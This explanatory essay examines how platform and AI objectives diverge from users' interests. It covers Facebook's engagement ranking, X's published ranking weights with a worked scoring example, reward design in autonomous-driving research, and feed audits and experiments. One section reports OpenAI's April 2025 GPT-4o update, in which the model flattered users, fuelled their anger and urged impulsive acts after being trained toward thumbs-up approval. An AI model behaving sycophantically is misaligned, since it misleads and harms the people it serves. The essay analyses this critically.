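In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's researchers looked into his complaint and found something similar. According to Metz, a memo that November reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers.

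That is only a correlation. A post about race might attract both anger and clicks however Facebook ranked it. The political parties that Facebook's researchers interviewed in 2019 described the effect of the change more directly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative posts, but Facebook also received similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

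Tests gave better evidence than the interviews and the click figures, because Facebook changed one part of the objective and watched the output change. Its formula had a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Hagey and Horwitz report that when Facebook reduced this component for posts about health and civic matters, less false content spread.

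The change partly worked as intended. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

Andy Stone, a company spokesman, responded to the Journal's report by denying that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, many of which are older than Facebook. That is a fair reply to a claim that ranking caused polarization, but it doesn't address the researchers' narrower finding that publishers and parties had changed what they posted to suit the formula.

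### MSI as a means to usage

MSI was itself a proxy, judging by the documents, for how often people used Facebook. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September the company had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI no longer worked for "growing sessions" (visits) and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

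Facebook responded more slowly to anger. The memo on negative comments dates from November 2018. Facebook removed downstream MSI for health and civic posts in the spring of 2020, and planned to cut the angry reaction to zero points around October of that year, after an interim weight of 1.5. It therefore took about five months to correct a loss of users and nearly two years to stop rewarding angry reactions. Part of the difference may be that adding video to a feed is easier than working out which angry comments are harmful. Still, we would expect this order if a company first notices the faults that hurt its own figures.

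In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the downstream change beyond health and civic posts. Stepanov reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is strong evidence about the objective because it shows which quantity had priority when two conflicted. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood that users would comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for such topics the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

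*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good at all. The employee answered "probably", because usage drops at once wherever Facebook turns ranking off. But the employee also worried that ranking let users keep bad friendships without consequences, since they would seldom see posts from someone with whom they shared no interests, and that people therefore shared fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A drop in usage does show that people prefer a ranked feed in the moment but, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it doesn't show whether they value the feed or find it hard to put down.

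### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter released the code of its recommendation system on 31 March 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. It had to publish the weights in its engagement formula in a separate file. Engineers change the weights so often that Twitter stored them apart from the code, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* No major platform had published its engagement formula before.

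Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click on the author's profile and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an online guide to the code, lists 75 for a reply that the author then engaged with. Other accounts from the time differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 retweets, perhaps because Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it.

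In January 2026 the company, now called X, published a new system in which a neural network based on the Grok language model predicts how each user will react to each post. The release did not disclose the weight given to each reaction, so readers could learn that a block counts against a post but not by how much. It also omitted the network's internal parameters and the data behind it, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Researchers called it a "redacted version", Çelebi (2026) reported in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*. In May, X released an update with what it described as a runnable pipeline (X, 2026). But Roberg (2026) found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code referred to more than sixty settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a file that X had not included.

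X finally published working weights on 13 August 2026, the date given in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security site. The company also promised a feature showing users whether its ranking systems had affected their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. These figures match the Business Insider analysis that Social Media Today summarises.

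### One post against another

Suppose X has to rank two posts for the same user, a photograph of a rescued dog and a demand that cyclists pay road tax. The calculation below uses the real weights with invented probabilities. It counts only likes and replies to keep the sum short, although the full formula has about sixty terms.

| | Rescued dog | Road tax for cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
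| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.118 | 0.285 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| August 2026, if user and author follow each other | 0.150 | 0.415 |

With the August weights, the dog post scores (0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.005) = 0.075, and the road tax post scores (0.5 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.115. The road tax post ranks higher even though more than three times as many people would like the dog post. The 2023 weights favoured the road tax post even more, because a reply then counted for 27 likes instead of 10.

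The last row shows a recent change. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for each other's original posts, which makes it 20. If the dog post comes from a friend and the road tax post from a stranger, the dog post now wins by 0.150 to 0.086, because X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. If both authors are friends, however, the road tax post leads by more than before, because among friends the bonus favours whoever starts the longest thread.

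The weights alone don't show that X prefers quarrels, although *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* draws that conclusion from how much more replies count than likes. The weights multiply predicted chances, and people like posts far more often than they reply to them. If a typical user is ten times as likely to like a post as to reply, the August weights give the two actions equal influence on average. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, according to comments in X's code, the company set the weights partly with this in mind.

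Negative terms can also change the ranking. Reporting a post has a weight of −234, so even a one in 5,000 predicted chance that the user would report the road tax post would cut its score by 0.047, leaving it at 0.068, below the dog post. The formula uses this user's predicted chance of reporting the post, not the number of reports already made, so the users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were wrong for the same reason.

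Another change since 2023, which has had less attention, makes the formula rely more on impulse. Twitter's old formula ignored how long people paused over a post, and Narayanan was glad of this because people can't help staring at things they would never choose to endorse. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Thirty seconds would add 0.12, more than the whole August score of either post, though X may rescale the prediction before using it.

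### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented failure of an assistant's objective, which took place over five days in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

For each update, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error as several reward signals score its answers. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

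The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone reducing the primary signal's weight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3, even though the primary signal still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher.

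OpenAI then tested the candidate before release. It generally did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time but did not ask the expert testers to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

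The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-up. A model that had learnt to get them by flattery would do well on the test, even though the flattery was a reason not to release it. The test also measured usage patterns, which helped OpenAI decide which candidates to release. Usage could therefore influence which models people got, even though OpenAI does not list it among its training signals. This resembles the outer layer of selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although OpenAI's testers and managers also influenced the decision.

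The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later one, it committed to treating behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, add an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates.

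The feasible alternative is unusually clear in this case. It was the previous version of the same model, and OpenAI showed that it judged that version better for users by going back to it. The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and because OpenAI combined several changes, we can't tell from its statement how sycophantic the model would have become with the thumbs signal alone. It hasn't published the weights either. OpenAI describes a bad proxy and a bad decision, which fall short of the disloyalty that Lange writes about.

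### Reward functions for driving

In academic work on driving, by contrast, the formulas are open to inspection, but no customers ride in the cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers in which researchers trained a driving system by reinforcement learning. They devised eight checks for a reward function and applied them to the papers, examining ten of the papers in particular detail. Failing any of the first four checks means that the function has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

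| Check | What Knox and colleagues found, or their example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward habits instead of results? | 13 of the 19 did, and 2 more arguably |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a trip that ended in a crash to staying parked |
| How much risk of a crash does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than the risk from a drunk teenage driver |
| Can the car score well by behaving badly? | No catastrophic cases, but one car clung to the centre of the track |
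| Does it omit a result that matters? | Example: rewarding progress but ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Does it count a result twice? | Example: a collision penalty and a repair bill for the same dent |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper leave out part of the set-up? | 9 of 10 did |

The habits in the first row included staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking and not changing lanes. These are usually signs of good driving, but each is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian is behaving oddly at the kerb. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Designers reward such habits as hints because the results that matter, such as arriving safely, come only at the end of a trip and give the system little to learn from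 along the way. Some methods of adding hints provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed whether its hints had this property.

The third check depends on an idea from utility theory. Take three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. For any sensible reward function there is some chance of success, *p*, at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

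value of staying parked = p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of crash)

At the indifference point, the chance of success, p, is just high enough for driving to score the same on average as staying parked. If the chance is any higher, driving scores better. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful 1 km trip scores 30, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −10. Then p is 1/4, which means one successful trip for every three crashes. If the car covers half a kilometre before each crash, those four trips total 2.5 km, or 0.83 km per crash. Somebody who drove 20 km a day at this rate would crash about 24 times a day.

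The published reward functions were not much stricter. Knox and colleagues compared them with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They also made a rough estimate for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit, assuming these drivers crash 37 times as often as when sober. Even the strictest of the nine functions would give a favorable score to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. Multiplying the two figures gives 74,000 times the crash rate of sober teenagers.

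A reasonable standard requires a very large crash penalty. To set the standard at 100,000 km between crashes on trips of 1 km, the function above would have to score a crash at about −3 million instead of −10. Researchers have a practical reason to avoid such numbers, because a system that is still learning to drive would correctly learn that it should not drive, and might then stay parked for ever. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty in steps until it reaches its true value. That seems right for any car meant for public roads. It is less pressing for simulations, and they agree that one of the nine functions, which came from a racing video game, should not be judged by road standards.

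A lenient function also doesn't guarantee a dangerous car. In the example, a successful trip still scores 40 points more than a crash, so the system will avoid crashes whenever doing so loses it no points elsewhere. The leniency becomes dangerous when taking a risk saves time, because the function penalizes the risk too little.

The 19 functions come from research papers and don't describe the cars that companies run as taxis. Whatever the exact figures, Waymo's crash record shows that its cars plainly don't drive as badly as these functions would allow. That record doesn't reveal the weights in Waymo's cost function. California requires companies to report each collision and how often the software or a safety driver ends autonomous driving, but these official measures leave out even more. Miles per disengagement, for instance, combines only distance and one kind of event. A company could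 improve it by telling safety drivers to intervene less, which would probably lead to more collisions.

### What the companies say about engagement

In January 2018 Zuckerberg presented the MSI change as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing time. Hagey and Horwitz found that time on the platform did fall, while Metz, citing an internal note, reports that the time people spent looking at their News Feeds rose. Both can be true if people watched fewer videos and scrolled more. The public statement was accurate about time but left out part of the motive, since the memos show that the company was also trying to stop a fall in comments and keep people coming back each day.

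Zuckerberg also told Congress that increasing the time people spend on Facebook was never the company's goal. Cameron and colleagues contrast this with the company's warnings to investors that less engagement could seriously harm its revenue. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can depend on engagement without telling its engineers to maximise it. But his denial concerned time spent, not comments or daily visits, and Facebook's documents show that it set targets for interactions.

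Some staff saw no conflict. In an internal training video about the 2018 change, one employee argued that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them, which is the simplest form of the argument from competition. The memos on India suggest that competitive pressure is real. It worked there within months, but on a problem that showed up in the usage figures.

In its two statements from 2025, OpenAI makes a promise about satisfaction but gives no policy on engagement itself. It doesn't mention advertising or explain how much usage patterns count when it decides on a release. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but it is still a form of approval, and someone who depends on a flattering assistant may be very satisfied with it.

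### What a published formula leaves open

Narayanan separates three things an outsider would need to know about a feed: how the company has configured it, what its models have learnt, and how users and the system influence each other over time. Publishing the ranking formula's weights helps outsiders understand the configuration, and a company can do it without releasing any code. The models are harder to release because they contain traces of users' behaviour, but they also contain much of what outsiders need to know. X's formula doesn't mention anger, but if angry posts get replies, a network trained to predict replies will learn to score them highly, and reading the code won't reveal this. Similarly, an assistant's reward model may have learnt that people like to be agreed with.

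Even a published number can be hard to interpret. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this does not necessarily mean two to four times the audience. A higher score leads to more views, which lead to more reactions and then to new predictions, so the final effect could be smaller or larger.

The numbers also go out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release with the help of an AI model, records five successive weights for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same months the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and says such posts get no credit for the replies they are likely to draw. Mick could not confirm that this feature was on, because one switch for it is missing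 from the public code.

Leaked documents have a different weakness because the leaker selects them. Haugen chose what to take from Facebook, and an employee's memo about outrage is one person's reading of the data, sometimes followed by replies from colleagues who disagree. A company's own post-mortem has the opposite bias. OpenAI's is frank about a bad decision, but OpenAI chose what to include.

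The limits of reading code are clearest in X's latest attempt to reduce ragebait. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to a study that had found X's feed favoured posts written to enrage people. He acknowledged that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause, since angry replies brought people more such posts. He wrote that X had since given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes the claim, and its reporter remarks that their own feed suggested otherwise. The boost is in the code, but it adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. The code can't show whether people now see less ragebait, so someone would have to record what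 the feed shows them to find out.

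## Audits of what social media feeds show people

Auditors usually compare the posts an algorithm chose for a person with the newest posts from the accounts that person follows, collected at the same time. The person's own choices shape both lists, so a difference between them points to the algorithm. A count of the angry posts in the person's feed is, by itself, weak evidence of the algorithm's effect, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order.

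If the algorithm picks the angriest posts from the accounts someone follows, that person may like those posts best but have no way to ask for them. An auditor can check by showing the person the algorithm's picks and other posts from the same accounts, then asking which they want.

### Twitter in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in all. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and covered the screen so that nobody read them early. The researchers separately fetched the ten newest tweets for the chronological list, then shuffled the two sets together.

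Participants rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and how it changed their feelings about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The averages below come from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper (Milli and colleagues, 2023).

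| Measure | Chronological | Algorithmic | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
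| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much participants' averages vary. Reporting differences in standard deviations lets researchers compare questions with different scales, but it can make a modest difference sound large. The 0.47 for anger is about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and the rise in hostility amounts to one extra hostile tweet for every 32 shown.

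Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm left readers feeling slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back.

The last two rows bear most directly on misalignment. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. The algorithm thus kept people on the platform longer without showing them much more of what they said they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this pattern when posts appeal to impulse, but the audit did not test whether impulse was the cause.

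The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the algorithm increased the hostility that both left-leaning and right-leaning users saw. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

The audit also found that Elon Musk's tweets appeared 151 times in the chronological lists and 1,387 times in the algorithmic ones, far more than any other account's. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The counts show that the feed amplified his tweets, but either special code or very high predicted engagement could have caused this. Auditors have the same difficulty identifying any objective, because they see only the feed's output.

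### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each reader had judged. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

However, this feed reduced partisan content almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side, and it reduced hostility by showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer insults to Democrats but about as many insults to Republicans. The feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side. It gave users more of what they wanted but possibly did little for public debate.

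Part of the problem was how the researchers broke ties. With only three possible answers, many tweets get the same score. If someone says yes to 14 of 20 tweets, a random draw decides which ten they see. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. It also didn't lower readers' ratings of what they saw, since it only chose between tweets they had rated equally.

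The pool of posts was tiny, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of it. A platform with millions of posts might find courteous ones from the other side that people would welcome. But nobody used the third feed in daily life, so the exercise can't show whether people would have kept using it.

### Which findings repeat

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, audited the same platform late in 2023 with 243 participants. Their extension recorded one ordinary week. It then restricted each person to the algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order.

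In the algorithmic week, the algorithm led people to load about 700 more tweets and react to about 20 more than in the chronological week, but it did not make them noticeably more satisfied. Their satisfaction was 3.21 out of 5, against 3.23 in the chronological week. Similarly, Milli and colleagues' participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones. People were most satisfied, at 3.38, in the ordinary week, when 43% of them had seen tweets from both feeds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike losing the choice of feed.

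The two audits seem to disagree about whether the algorithm favours extreme content. Wang and colleagues expected it to favour extreme news sources that shared the reader's politics, and found the opposite. But they scored news outlets, while Milli and colleagues' participants judged tweets. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 test, an insult attached to a link from a moderate newspaper would count as moderate, and an insult with no link would not count at all. Only 0.94% of tweets in the algorithmic week linked to news, compared with 3.26% in the chronological week. So the algorithm may have chosen both milder news sources and angrier tweets. Wang and colleagues' summary also calls the algorithm's news slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

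Wang and colleagues also found that people saw two-thirds of their tweets in the ordinary week outside the two home feeds, in places such as profile pages. An audit of the home feeds alone may therefore miss most of what a person sees on the platform.

### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in general instead of about each post. They collected both feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used each participant's survey answers to rank 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

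A language model then labelled the values in each post. People disagree about which values a post expresses, so the model adjusted its labels to each reader. *Whose Values?* (2025), which describes the tool, found that people agreed with these personalised labels more than with labels other people gave.

Epstein and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). A person's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values X favoured when it chose which of those posts to promote to the "For You" feed. So people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, and X tended to pick the posts that suited them less. The tendency is weak, and the feed was far from the reverse of what people value.

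X favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and passed over posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The results differed by party:

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts X promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
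| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. But the table shows that likes and reposts went to posts that fitted people's values. Replies were the exception, probably because people also use them to object.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop. When someone replies to a post that annoys them, the model predicts that they are more likely to reply to similar posts. Under X's 2023 weights, raising the chance of a reply from 1% to 2% adds as much to a post's score as raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points. The feed then shows the person more annoying posts, which gives them more chances to reply.

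The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data predate X's change to replies among friends, so the data can't confirm or refute Nikita Bier's claim that ragebait has since fallen.

The party gap is better supported because it also appeared in the repeat study, but its size is less certain. In an article on Stuff, members of the team wrote that promoted content is "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats. That ratio is unreliable because the Republican figure is so close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study.

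Epstein suggested in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the gap may exist because there is more right-wing content on X or because Democrats are more inclined to reply to posts they dislike. The study also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform were closer to Republicans' values. A model that learns from all users' engagement could therefore promote such posts even to Democrats who never reply.

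Participants thought the feed suited their values better than it did. If this is common, it weakens the argument that dissatisfied users will leave, since people are unlikely to leave over a mismatch they haven't noticed.

### Audits with artificial accounts

Researchers can also audit a feed without recruiting anyone, by creating accounts and controlling how they behave. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 American election. GPT-4o controlled the accounts, playing 14 invented people with fixed political views. The accounts' "For You" feeds had more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than their chronological feeds. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost overall, and right-leaning accounts saw fewer of them.

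These accounts could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore the post, but they never wrote a reply. What they saw therefore can't have been a response to angry replies of their own. This gives some support to the idea that X's model applies what it has learnt from other users, but only limited support, because opening the replies may send X a similar signal to writing one.

The accounts also behaved unlike people. Their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one post in five, while Wang and colleagues' participants liked, reposted or commented on fewer than one in fifty. The "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so Morosini and colleagues measured the combined effect of ranking and a different pool of posts. Epstein and colleagues avoided this by comparing only posts from followed accounts.

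*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that accounts trained to look Democratic or Republican got more videos attacking the other party than praising their own. The skew was stronger for the Republican accounts. The attacking videos had more views and likes in total, but per view, engagement was much the same for both kinds, and the praising videos drew more comments. If X promotes hostile posts because people reply to them, TikTok may well promote attacking videos for some other reason.

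Findings about TikTok also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a more careful way to test the app's controls. The researchers clone an account after an initial period of viewing, then use a different control on each copy, so the copies start with the same history. They caution that a control such as "Not interested" can have a measurable effect and still do much less than users expect.

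Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. Before those studies, critics had feared for years that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* notes that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. Most of the detailed evidence in this field is about X, and there is no good reason to assume that Instagram behaves the same way.

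### Compared with what?

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, lists a convincing baseline among the four things an audit needs. X offers a chronological feed, which is a convenient baseline but has its own biases. In Milli and colleagues' data, the typical chronological tweet was 92 minutes old and the typical algorithmic one was about 15 hours old. The chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, as Moehring and colleagues object, and many of these belong to news organisations. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feed and 14 times in the algorithmic one.

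Some of the gap in anger may therefore come from Reuters. If neutral headlines take up much of the chronological list, almost any other selection will look more emotional. An auditor could check this by allowing each account only one post. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes comparing a feed with content the user has agreed to see, by default a random sample of it. That would remove the preference for new posts, but an account that posted 50 times a day would still have 50 chances of being selected.

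Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one is also biased toward understating the algorithm's effect, because the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm too. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write the kind of posts it promotes. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effect on what people post could be larger than the difference they measured.

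The other yardstick, what people say they want, may be unreliable, and economists often trust behaviour more. Participants may give answers that make them look good, or get tired after twenty tweets. They might also say they don't want to see a tweet about a massacre but still think they ought to see it. A wish to look good seems unlikely to explain Milli and colleagues' results, though, because participants asked for as many attacks on their opponents as the algorithm was already giving them. People trying to look fair-minded would probably have asked for fewer.

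Questions about general values may also fail to capture what people want from a feed, since someone who cares deeply about nature may open X for the football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested feeds ranked by values that users chose and weighted themselves. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants were able to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. This shows that ranking by values is technically feasible, but not that it makes people better off. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed of nothing but one's own values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

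Behaviour and stated preference are both flawed measures of what users want, so a feed that does well on one and badly on the other needs a closer look. The clearest case is political tweets on Twitter in 2023, which are good evidence that the algorithm gave users something other than what they wanted, but weaker evidence that it harmed them. Someone who feels slightly worse about Republicans after reading a tweet may soon forget it, or may read a thousand more like it over the year. Milli and colleagues asked only about the moment after reading, so their data can't show whether users were briefly irritated or changed their attitudes lastingly.

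## Field experiments that change the feed

To find out whether a feed has lasting effects, researchers have to give similar people different feeds and wait. Field experiments do this, but their results cover only the alternative feeds that researchers try and the outcomes they measure.

The usual political outcome is affective polarization. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate the supporters of each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

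### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In studies published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and, in a separate experiment, removed reshared posts. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

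Research that Moehring and colleagues review found that a chronological feed changed what people saw a good deal, showing them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. People on a chronological feed also used the platforms less, but they felt much the same about the other party as people who weren't on one.

This is strong evidence that returning to a newest-first feed would not have calmed American politics within three months. It is weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking was harmless, because a chronological feed also has faults, and extra political content might have cancelled out some benefit. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, Meta also had to approve each change in advance, which limited what the academics could test.

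### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X offered its users both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed. The researchers then assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. Some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

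Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

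Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated change was 0.02 standard deviations, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

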